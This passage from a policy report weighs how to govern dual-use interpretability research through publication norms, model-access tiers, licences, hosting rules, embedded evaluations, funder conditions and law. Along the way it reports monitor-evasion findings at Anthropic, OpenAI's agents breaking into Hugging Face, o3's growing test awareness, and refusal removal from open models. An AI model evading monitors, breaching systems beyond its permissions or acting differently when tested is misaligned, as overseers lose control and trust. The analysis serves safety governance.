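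The NSA knew things about foreign codes that no university reviewer could know, which is the best argument for consulting an agency like it. It also had an interest in the outcome, because good public encryption makes eavesdropping harder. An AI company that reviewed outside papers about its safeguards would also have both inside knowledge and a stake in the result.

These cases suggest that withholding works best for specific details that few people have and others cannot easily work out. The exact features a company monitors are like the toxin's genetic sequence. A general fact about how networks represent refusal is more like nuclear fission, because other groups can find it with ordinary tools.

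### What secrecy costs

Publication also exposes mistakes, which are common in interpretability research. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks that learn group operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers train a small network to combine the items correctly and then try to work out how it does so.

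Even a task as simple as adding hours on a clock can be done in more than one way. To add five and nine, a network could treat each hour as a turn of 30 degrees. Turns of 150 and 270 degrees add up to 420, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network could instead use remainders. Divided by 3, five leaves 2 and nine leaves 0, so the answer must leave 2. Divided by 4, five and nine each leave 1, so the answer must again leave 2. Only two o'clock meets both conditions. Because the two methods always agree, the network's answers cannot show which one it uses.

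Researchers had the same kind of disagreement about more complicated groups. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks used representation theory, which generalises turning by replacing each item with a matrix. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was incomplete and offered an explanation based on cosets, which are classes of items much like the clock's remainders. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both analyses, though careful, were incomplete, and presented a broader account that covered them.

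The same kind of mistake in a safety claim could be dangerous. If a company announced that it had found and removed the circuit behind a model's deception but kept the analysis secret, outsiders could not check whether the model had another route to the same behaviour. Still, the example is only weak evidence against differential publishing, because these were small networks doing abstract arithmetic, and the teams would still have published under Hobbhahn and Chan's rules. Errors are more likely to be missed in riskier results, which only a few trusted readers would check.

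Hobbhahn and Chan also say that publishing lets newcomers and people without good connections build on existing work, and that researchers take more care over their evidence when they expect criticism. They add that a public literature attracts people to the field, and they think making advanced AI safe will probably take many people working together.

Commenters on their post mainly disagreed about how much this is worth. One thought that people overestimated the benefits of publishing, and that making Anthropic's excellent research on transformer circuits public had probably done harm. The commenter said interest in that research had led to Hyena, an attention-free design, and suggested that invitation-only workshops could recruit researchers at less risk. Another replied that drawing many talented people into safety research would be a huge benefit if it worked. Neither offered a measurement.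 Citations provide some evidence of the capability gains, but nobody can count the safety researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

### What the laboratories say

The largest AI companies do much of the interpretability research, so their publication practices matter more than most proposed norms. Wasil and colleagues collected statements that several of them had made by 2023. Anthropic wrote that it rarely published capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, design and training, citing competition and safety.

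None of these statements was about interpretability. Anthropic's policy in particular depends on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research, and its own paper on induction heads shows how difficult that is. A rule against publishing capabilities work would not have prevented that paper's publication.

Wasil and colleagues knew of only one AI laboratory, Conjecture, that had disclosed a general rule for sharing information internally. Conjecture classifies its projects as secret, private or public. Wasil and colleagues propose that other laboratories set up review boards that include safety and security staff, and that researchers complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. They admit that a laboratory could game all of these procedures, which rely partly on its sincerely wanting to reduce the danger.

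Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company that cites safety as its reason for withholding research is sincere. The Partnership on AI observed that companies with internal reviews rarely publish the details, so it is often unclear whether they consider the effects on society at all. It also warned that a company might cite responsibility to justify a very restrictive policy when its real purpose was to protect intellectual property. A method that makes a model easier to control is valuable to competitors as well as to safety researchers, so a company could keep it secret for commercial reasons and still truthfully say that publication carries risks.

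## Can access to models and tools be controlled instead?

A published finding about a model is of little use to someone who cannot access the model's internals. Developers could therefore let researchers publish freely but control who may inspect or change those internals. They already use access control against misuse in general. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists access control and monitoring as the two safeguards that apply when a developer deploys a model. The difficulty for interpretability is that safety researchers and saboteurs often need the same access.

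### Five levels of access

A developer can give an outsider anything from the text of a model's answers to a full copy of its weights. Each level in the table includes everything above it.

| What the outsider gets | Research it allows | Misuse it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Tests of behaviour, but no view of the internals | Harmful requests, reworded until one succeeds |
| Probabilities of possible next words | Measuring how close a model came to a different answer | Finding a successful rewording faster |
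| Activations | Probes and sparse autoencoders | Profiling users; studying a monitor in order to evade it |
| Permission to change activations | Steering; testing whether a part causes a behaviour | Steering past refusal or towards censorship |
| Weights | Model editing and retraining | Permanent alterations, and copies that nobody supervises |

Even letting users see a model's output probabilities as well as its text helps both safety testers and attackers. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 97 per cent of the time, and a rewording lowers this to 80 per cent. Someone who sees only text and tries each version once has a 78 per cent chance of getting two refusals (0.97 × 0.80) and learning nothing. Someone who sees the probabilities learns immediately that the rewording made refusal less likely. This helps a safety tester find a weakness before the model has given a harmful answer,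 but it also shows an attacker which kinds of rewording to pursue.

The sycophancy vector shows how the other levels differ. A researcher who can read activations can compute *v* = (4, 2) and calculate the patient's conversation's score of 16. The researcher needs permission to intervene in order to move the activation from (3, 2) to (1, 1), and needs the weights to make a copy of the model that resists sycophancy for everyone who downloads it.

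Developers could give outsiders read-only access, which allows monitoring without letting them steer the model. But this would prevent outside researchers from testing whether the model uses what a probe finds, because that test requires intervening in the model.

### How structured access works

Under structured access, people use or study a model through a controlled service while someone else keeps the weights. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager highlighted researchers' need for services that reveal more of a model than commercial ones do. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built one to meet this need, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), and describe it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). A team at Northeastern University develops NDIF with a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and it runs on computers at the University of Illinois.

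In one of their examples, a researcher raises the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model, one of Meta's open-weight models. Given the words "The truth is the", the model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". An experiment like this goes through five steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer, naming the model, the prompt, the activations to read or change, and the results to keep. Nothing runs yet.
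2. Software converts these instructions into a graph, which records each calculation and where it connects to the model's own calculations. It sends the graph to NDIF as text.
3. NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that it has already loaded. A very large model occupies many processors, each of which receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
4. The model processes the prompt, and the researcher's calculations run at the chosen points. Several people's experiments can share one copy of the model.
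5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph connects to the model in two ways. A getter copies a value from the model into the researcher's calculation, and a setter puts a result back. To correct the sycophantic medical chatbot, a getter would fetch *h*, the researcher's part of the graph would compute *h* − 0.5*v*, and a setter would replace *h* with the result. In the paper's notation, the model has values *V* and operations *A*, and the researcher adds values *V*′ and operations *A*′. A getter is a pair from *V* × *A*′, and a setter is a pair from *V*′ × *A*. The combined graph must contain no loops, so a calculation cannot change a value it has to read first.

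This design would also suit an operator who wanted to control access. If the operator accepted graphs with getters and rejected any with setters, users could read activations but not change them. The operator would also have to restrict what users get back. The software can reach a model's weights, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note, so a user who could save those could copy the model piece by piece.

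NDIF does not need such limits because the models it hosts, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are already open-weight. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, all the models are open for public use, and people who register can get a free key. But NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computing to research and education users who have a US affiliation or collaborator.

The service mainly addresses cost. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors to run, which few universities can provide. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that most researchers study models far weaker than the best available. Among the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing would yield about 25 per cent.

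A company could run the same kind of service for a closed model. It could record every experiment, reject some of them and cancel a user's access, none of which is possible with downloaded weights. Deciding what to reject would be hard, because a safety researcher testing how easily a model's refusals can be disabled would submit much the same experiment as someone who wants to disable them. The company would therefore have to vet users as well as experiments. It would also see its critics' unpublished work, and its engineers could use any findings that improved the model.

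Structured access would also do little about capability externalities, because these can arise from a researcher's ideas alone. If Anthropic's induction heads team had worked entirely through an access-controlled service, the designers of H3 could still have read the paper.

### Licences on tools

Interpretability researchers also release tools and artefacts. An important example is the feature dictionary, a sparse autoencoder already trained for a particular model, often with labels for its features. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of these dictionaries for the company's open-weight Gemma models. A published dictionary saves other researchers the expense of training their own.

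A licence could allow people to use a dictionary on condition that they do not weaken a model's safeguards, but this condition would be hard to enforce. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that ten leading developers all set similar terms for their models in 2023 by publishing lists of prohibited uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Practice may have improved since. But unlike a company that runs a model on its own computers, the publisher of a dictionary cannot see what people do with it after they download it.

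Such a licence would mostly influence people with something to lose, such as a business that wants to avoid a lawsuit, and would do little to deter an anonymous uploader. An uploader who wants to remove a model's refusals does not need the dictionary, since averages of the model's own activations are enough. A dictionary is more useful for finding narrower targets, such as the features that a particular monitor uses. A developer that monitors a closed model with a dictionary would do better to keep the dictionary private than to rely on a licence.

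### What hosting platforms can do

Most people who want an altered model download one that somebody else has made, so the sites that host models have some influence. Hugging Face's rules apply to models as well as to text and images. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy from August 2026 with commentary, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use what they upload to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and must do so before uploading it. ConductAtlas summarises this as a duty on every user but elsewhere labels it as one for Australian users, so it is unclear who must comply.

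The duty depends on what an upload could help people produce, regardless of how it was made, so it could cover a retrained model as well as one with refusal removed. Someone who strips a model of nearly all its refusals, including those on terrorism, has plainly not minimised the risk. If the platform agrees, it can take down the model or close the account. According to ConductAtlas, the platform has also reserved the power to moderate kinds of content the policy does not list.

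Hugging Face still hosts thousands of models altered to remove refusals. This is consistent with Jernite's view that an altered model is not necessarily harmful. If the site removed them all, the police and security researchers who use such models would lose a source of them. A narrower rule could keep the models available but require people to identify themselves and state a purpose before downloading.

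Some evidence suggests that Hugging Face has been slow to act against a clearer harm. A July 2026 letter to the company, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), quotes a finding that it had "virtually no safeguards" against the generation of sexual images of people without their consent. Researchers from the group AI Forensics had set up applications on the site without advertising them as sexual. Of the requests they received, 73 per cent were sexual, and more than 80 per cent of those sought to undress or sexualise a person. Nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests involved a minor. The letter concerns image tools, not interpretability, but a platform that struggles to police these tools would probably find it even harder to judge which altered language models are dangerous.

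A developer could also ask the platform to remove an altered copy of its model. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices about intellectual property, and the developer might argue that the uploader broke the model's licence, but it would first have to show that the breach infringed its intellectual property. If the uploader files a valid reply, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action. A developer might do this for one popular model but is unlikely to do it for thousands of copies.

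Removing altered models from a platform would not stop a skilled person, but it might discourage people with little skill or patience. Garcia and colleagues found that application builders tend to use whatever is easiest to install. A platform could therefore reduce the use of altered models without deleting them, either by not recommending them or by not offering them in a ready-to-run form.

### When the weights are public

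Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy permanently has the highest level of access. The developer can improve the next version but cannot change the copies or see what people do with them. CBS News contrasts this with a recent case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

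Controls on a closed model therefore lose much of their value when an open-weight model of similar ability appears. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, concedes that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims that it beat two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If these self-reported results are right, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies by task, and a safeguard on closed models could already be irrelevant for one kind of misuse while still delaying another.

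Controlling access is therefore most effective before release, when a developer can still keep the weights private. But keeping them private hinders interpretability research, because researchers without an arrangement with a developer depend on open-weight models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models make AI more transparent and let people find and repair weaknesses. Amodei disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought it at least as likely that they make it harder.

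Both positions are partly right about interpretability. Open weights have let thousands of people study refusal and others remove it. The transparency argument is strongest for models too weak to add much to what criminals can already do, which are also the models most interpretability papers have used. It is weaker for frontier models, because released weights cannot be recalled if a model's capabilities were misjudged.

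### Who checks the closed models?

Keeping weights private lets a developer control access, but it also lets the developer choose who can check its claims about the model. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits require white-box access, which lets auditors inspect a model's internals.

Outside evaluators have usually had much less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that they often get limited access, limited information and little time. A European Union code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". A developer that dislikes an assessor's request can therefore decide that it isn't appropriate.

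Developers have a security reason for caution. If an evaluator connects to a model's internals over the internet, a thief who steals the evaluator's password may be able to copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a hidden fault. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access like that of an employee who assesses the same risks. They use company laptops, and guards or staff may escort them. Courts protect secret source code in a similar way in patent cases, where the other side's experts read it on a secured computer, take no copies away and have every visit logged.

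Two such assessments took place in 2026. In March, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the monitors overlook an agent's activity, and called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers could not have discovered it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

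The other assessment took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools to help, though the tools were often unreliable. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

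Both teams studied monitors, transcripts and logs rather than activations, so they tested embedded access more than white-box auditing. Charnock and colleagues recommend white-box access for evaluators assessing whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. They want it for checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, because some bad behaviour is visible partway through training but not later. The model may have stopped behaving that way, or it may have stopped writing its reasoning down. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, for instance, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be under test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. If a later version stopped writing this, a transcript could not show whether it still recognised tests, but a probe might if someone had compared its readings across checkpoints.

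An assessor with this much access could also leak a weakness or take an idea to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting what assessors can take off-site and making them wait before they join a competitor, much as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. They point out that a company's own employees may be free to move directly to a competitor, so a tightly restricted assessor could pose less risk. This reasonably addresses the concern about capability externalities, although a waiting period only delays the transfer of what someone has learned.

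Assessors also have to be free to report bad news, and the early arrangements were weak on this point. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, apart from an agreed description of its scope and terms. The report in which METR included its Anthropic findings also left out some context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues want stricter terms:

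- Assessors get whatever information they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must tell them.
- They publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.
- They declare conflicts of interest, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
- They can take a serious concern to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if nobody deals with it.

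The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings while still disclosing that an assessment had taken place. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would give the least protection when the findings mattered most. Charnock and colleagues recommend guarantees that companies cannot block publication.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, and Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. All of this is voluntary, so a company can invite assessors when it expects to do well, and one with more to hide can decline. Inspectors in older industries do not need an invitation. At least two work permanently at each US nuclear power plant, and US slaughterhouses cannot process animals for food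 without a federal inspector present.

Few organisations can do these assessments, also, and each can send only a few people. They can check whether a company's account of its model is accurate, but they cannot replace a larger community of researchers who find mistakes by repeating one another's work, as separate teams did with group operations. For closed models, a developer could come closer to that kind of scrutiny by giving many researchers read-only access through a service like NDIF and allowing only those vetted by an independent body to intervene. The developer would have to trust that body's judgement about whom to admit, including past critics of the company.

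## What can funders require?

A team that works on downloaded models usually needs funding, even though it doesn't need the developer's permission. A funder can choose which topics to support, review a project's risks before releasing any money, set security and publication terms in the grant agreement, and stop later payments if the team breaks those terms. Unlike a journal, a funder can act before the research produces findings that could leak.

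A funder's influence over a project shrinks as it pays out the grant. Suppose a foundation gives an interpretability team $400,000 in four equal instalments, one at the start of each year, and the team finds a way past a monitor halfway through the third year. The foundation can withhold only the last $100,000, which a team with an important result might gladly give up. Refusing future grants is a stronger threat, because it affects everything the team hopes to do next. The US government relies heavily on this threat in its rules for dangerous biological research, which are the most developed example of funders controlling dual-use research.

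### The US rules on dangerous biology

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged three earlier policies. It divided risky research into two categories. A project belonged to Category 1 if it met three tests:

- It used a pathogen or toxin from a set of official lists.
- Experts would expect a non-trivial chance of one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment.
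- The university or the funding agency judged that someone could use the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

Category 2 covered work likely to produce or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

The lead researcher made the initial assessment and declared any concern in the grant application. If the agency liked the science, a committee at the university checked the assessment, weighed the benefits against the risks and drafted a plan to reduce those risks, including those of communicating the results. The agency then decided whether to approve the plan. For Category 2, a panel convened by the agency's parent department also advised on whether to fund the work. Researchers who came across a covered result partway through a project had to stop and report it. Researchers who broke the rules could lose the grant, and their university could lose other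 federal funding for the life sciences.

The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which described existing oversight as insufficient, called for a new policy, and suspended federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, which universities had already prepared to follow.

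The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came 14 months later. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Projects that might meet this definition can still get funding after a review.

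| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed agent or a potential pandemic pathogen, a listed outcome and a judgement of serious risk | Any biological agent, a listed outcome and possible serious consequences for society |
| Reviewers | University committee and funding agency, plus a departmental panel for Category 2 | University committee and funding agency, plus one review body for the whole government |
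| Result of review | Funding if the benefits justify the risks | No funding for dangerous research; possible funding for borderline projects |
| Penalty | Loss of current and future funding | Loss of current funding, up to five years without federal life sciences funds, and possible legal action |
| Purely computational work | Voluntary oversight by the university | Not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern |

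The new penalties go beyond losing a grant. Universities must agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law-firm summary on Mondaq, warns that the government could therefore sue a university over a false declaration under the False Claims Act, which covers recipients who obtain public money dishonestly. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the employer, which gives universities a strong reason to check what their staff declare.

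According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, agencies had 90 days from 20 July 2026, until 18 October, to create the review body. Funding agencies must issue guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, although another passage in the policy allows 180. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension of funded work lasts until both the guidance and the review system exist.

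### Lists or judgement?

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, a federal health agency, says the new policy improves clarity by replacing several complex and subjective standards with a single one (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

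A broad definition of dangerous research can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but it can also stop work that few people consider dangerous. The 2024 policy explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium out of the pathogens it added to Category 1, yet about half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. 虎嗅网 reports that all 40 remain suspended. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, made a similar objection to the original order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, warning that the order threatened research that protects Americans from disease. A list can miss a new danger, but researchers can at least tell from it which work is safe to begin.

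Any such system also depends on somebody referring the right projects. The departmental panel created in 2017 reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which sides with critics of the older rules. The low rejection rate could mean that the panel was lenient or that the proposals were sound. The small number of referrals is more informative, because the panel could not stop projects that nobody referred to it.

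The 2026 policy requires the funding agency to check every declaration in which researchers say their work is not covered, but lets the review body audit at most 25 per cent of them. The review body also may not be independent, because the agencies whose grants it reviews are responsible for setting it up, and government officials will sit on it.

### Does any of this cover interpretability?

Neither policy covers interpretability research on language models, because both are limited to the life sciences. Even in biology, the rules for computational work are less strict. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require universities to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy covers proposals to make a biological agent, even one designed by a computer, but generally not the design work alone. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk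 life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. The ban would therefore not normally apply to a team that examined the internals of a model trained on DNA without making anything in a laboratory.

The three tests for Category 1 could still serve as a template. Funders adapting them to interpretability might list the relevant models and the outcomes of concern, such as weaker refusals or the evasion of monitors, and then ask whether someone could use the result with little modification. A project on how open-weight models represent refusal would probably have qualified, but the work on induction heads would not. Rules copied from biology would miss most capability externalities, as would a panel that restricts only directly usable results.

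Under the 2026 policy, researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the authorities within 24 hours. This duty is the most useful part of the policy to copy, because it also covers results that nobody expected when the project began. However, it relies on researchers to recognise what they have found, and they can lose their funding if they fail to. That penalty would be harsh in interpretability, where experts disagree about which findings are dangerous.

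### Review as a condition of AI grants

Stanford University has tried a milder version of this for AI. Its AI institute withheld grant money until the winning researchers had completed a review of their project's possible effects on society (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Society Review*).

Each team wrote a short statement of the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explained how it would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statement. If the panel was not satisfied, it discussed the problems with the team and helped refine the plan. An ordinary university ethics board mainly protects the people who take part in a study, so it may never review a project that experiments only on a language model.

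The scheme covered 41 proposals in its first year. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often, along with harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Because the survey was small, the true figure for influence on design could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent.

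The participants reported these effects themselves, and researchers who depend on a grant programme have some reason to speak well of its procedures. The study also did not compare their projects with similar unreviewed ones, so it cannot show that the review prevented any harm. Still, the reported effects are more substantial than those of ethics review at NeurIPS, which mostly led to changes of wording. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because a team that has not yet begun can still choose a different experiment.

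The European Union includes a misuse check in its main research programme, Horizon Europe. Applicants must say whether their results could be misused, for example by criminals or terrorists. If they answer yes, experts can examine the proposal further, and the European Commission can require safeguards in the grant agreement. Its guidance for applicants has suggested measures such as appointing an independent ethics adviser, training staff or publishing only part of the results.

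The question covers knowledge as well as materials, so an interpretability team planning to study how monitors fail should answer yes. But applicants in every field get the same question and answer it themselves. An applicant who associates misuse with explosives may not think the question applies to a paper about activations. The question also does not address capability externalities, which involve no misuse in the ordinary sense.

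### What funders of interpretability ask for

Several AI safety funders pay for interpretability research. They include two philanthropic organisations, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, and the UK AI Security Institute, through its Alignment Project. None of them is publicly known to attach grant conditions about the misuse of interpretability findings or the risk that the research advances AI capabilities, and no one appears to have proposed a grant condition specific to interpretability. The funders' agreements may contain general ethics or security clauses that they could invoke in an extreme case.

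Grant conditions that limit dual-use harms would not be difficult to write. A funder could require a team to notify the funder before releasing a method that weakens safeguards, to keep certain artefacts on secured computers, or to stop work and ask for advice after an unexpected result. It could also require, as Casper suggests, that people doing risky work have no stake in the profits.

Finding somebody to make the decision is harder. NIH can draw on biosafety specialists and intelligence agencies, but a foundation may have only a few people who understand interpretability, and they probably know many of the applicants. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy requires university committees to have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. In a field as small as interpretability, a foundation might struggle to find five such people for every grant. Several funders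 could share one panel, which would also stop a team from taking a rejected project to a less cautious funder.

### Paying for safer topics

Nanda and Casper both think the choice of project matters more than rules about publication. This approach is practical for a funder, which can pay for different work instead of policing anyone.

A funder needs to know which topics are safer. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* sets out a sequence of options for researchers: leave interpretability for an area of AI safety with no use in building stronger models, move to a less risky topic within interpretability, or continue with a risky topic but share the results selectively. Mckernon and Shovelain compare the last option to keeping smallpox samples in a few secure laboratories for possible research. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, since an insight is much harder to contain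 than a virus.

Besides research on a model's values instead of its plans, Mckernon and Shovelain recommend very specialised work, such as Nanda's analysis of how one small network does arithmetic with remainders. An explanation of that network is unlikely to help anyone build a better chatbot. But the narrowness of such a project also limits what it can do for safety, and they acknowledge that general techniques developed along the way can have unforeseen uses. A funder that paid only for narrow projects would avoid most externalities but would probably also miss most breakthroughs.

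One post leaves open whether progress on symbol grounding, the problem of connecting the symbols inside an AI system to things in the world, would do more good than harm. It might let people build human values into AI, but it might also remove a limit on what AI can do. A commenter on the post thought the gain in control would outweigh the gain in capability, since a stronger system that people can direct may be safer than a weaker one they can't.

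Nanda would support some projects that advance capabilities. He thinks using interpretability to guide training could easily make models both stronger and safer, and he wants researchers to practise it and find out whether it damages the interpretability tools. A funder who followed Mckernon and Shovelain's preference for topics with no use in building stronger models would reject this work. But developers already train models this way, so whether it damages the tools will matter even if the funder doesn't pay to find out.

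Some topics that Mckernon and Shovelain would avoid are also already established. They warn against helping AI systems interpret themselves, but Barez and colleagues list models interpreting themselves as one of six main orientations in mechanistic interpretability, and automated interpretability as another. A funder could decline to support either, but this would mostly affect who does the work, not whether it is done.

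Refusing to fund a project achieves less when a company is likely to make the same discovery anyway. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a company will soon do so and keep it private. By refusing, a foundation prevents the capability gain in only one case out of five, but outside safety researchers lose the finding in all five. In the other four cases, the refusal still slows the spread of the gain, because a private discovery would spread more slowly than a published one. Even so, avoiding a topic makes most sense when few others are working on it. Mckernon and Shovelain concede that companies might do the work less cautiously if safety researchers left. But they suspect that commercially minded researchers already vastly outnumber safety researchers. If so, the safety researchers' departure would change little, and they could do more good elsewhere.

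A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by paying for work that mainly helps defenders, such as detecting altered models or making refusal harder to remove. It could also pay other teams to repeat important experiments. Replication seldom gives an attacker anything new, and Barez and colleagues note that the field has faced calls to make claims others can test and reproduce.

### Research that no grant pays for

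Grant conditions have no effect on companies that pay for their own research, and several of the findings and tools that caused concern came from companies. Anthropic's researchers published the work on induction heads, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, and Goodfire uses its own probes to train models.

Nobody appears to have measured the share of interpretability research that companies fund. Mckernon and Shovelain offer only a suspicion about the number of commercial researchers. Barez and colleagues' survey gives a slight indication of how much company and academic research overlap. Eight of its 27 authors list a company as an affiliation, and two of those eight also list a university. But affiliations don't show who paid for the authors' time, and one survey's authors are not a representative sample. Counting papers would also understate the companies' share, because companies need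 not publish what they learn.

Funders can extend their reach somewhat by attaching conditions to an institution as well as to a project. The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* called for reports on dangerous research at federally funded institutions to include work supported by other money, as far as the law permits. Under the 2026 policy, a university that takes federal life sciences money must report such work every year, even if a company paid for it. A foundation could similarly require a university laboratory to review all its interpretability projects, including those done with a company. The laboratory might accept this condition for a large grant, but it could decline a small one and rely on the company's money.

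The US government's experience suggests that this approach has a limit even for a very large funder. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and warned that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for funding later. This gives little incentive to a company that never intends to apply. The policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) also highlights. Interpretability funders have far less money to offer than the US government, and the companies they would most need to influence can easily do without it.

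## What do existing laws reach, and could a government restrict publication?

A law can bind companies that don't need grants, but no law in the European Union or the United States appears to single out interpretability research. The laws that affect it mostly apply to large developers.

| Law | Interpretability researcher | Model developer | Person who alters a model | Company that hosts models |
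|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt while the work remains research | Bound | Bound as a provider only after very heavy retraining | No specific duty for storing a model |
| California and New York frontier laws | Not bound | Bound if it trains the largest models | Probably not bound | Not bound |
| US export controls | Published work excluded; secret work may need a licence | Bound if the item is controlled | Same as the researcher | Same as the developer |

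### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models, not papers about them. It excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. A team that downloads a model, edits it in the laboratory and publishes its findings therefore has no duties under the Act. The team could take on duties if it tested an edited medical chatbot on real patients, because the exclusion for pre-market work does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

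Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. The Act waives the first two duties for openly licensed models unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of systemic-risk models also have to test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice for these providers calls for safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as attacks by fine-tuning.

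Someone who alters a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Refusal removal comes nowhere near that. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each word fragment, and running a model takes two. A model with 70 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion fragments therefore needed

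6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations,

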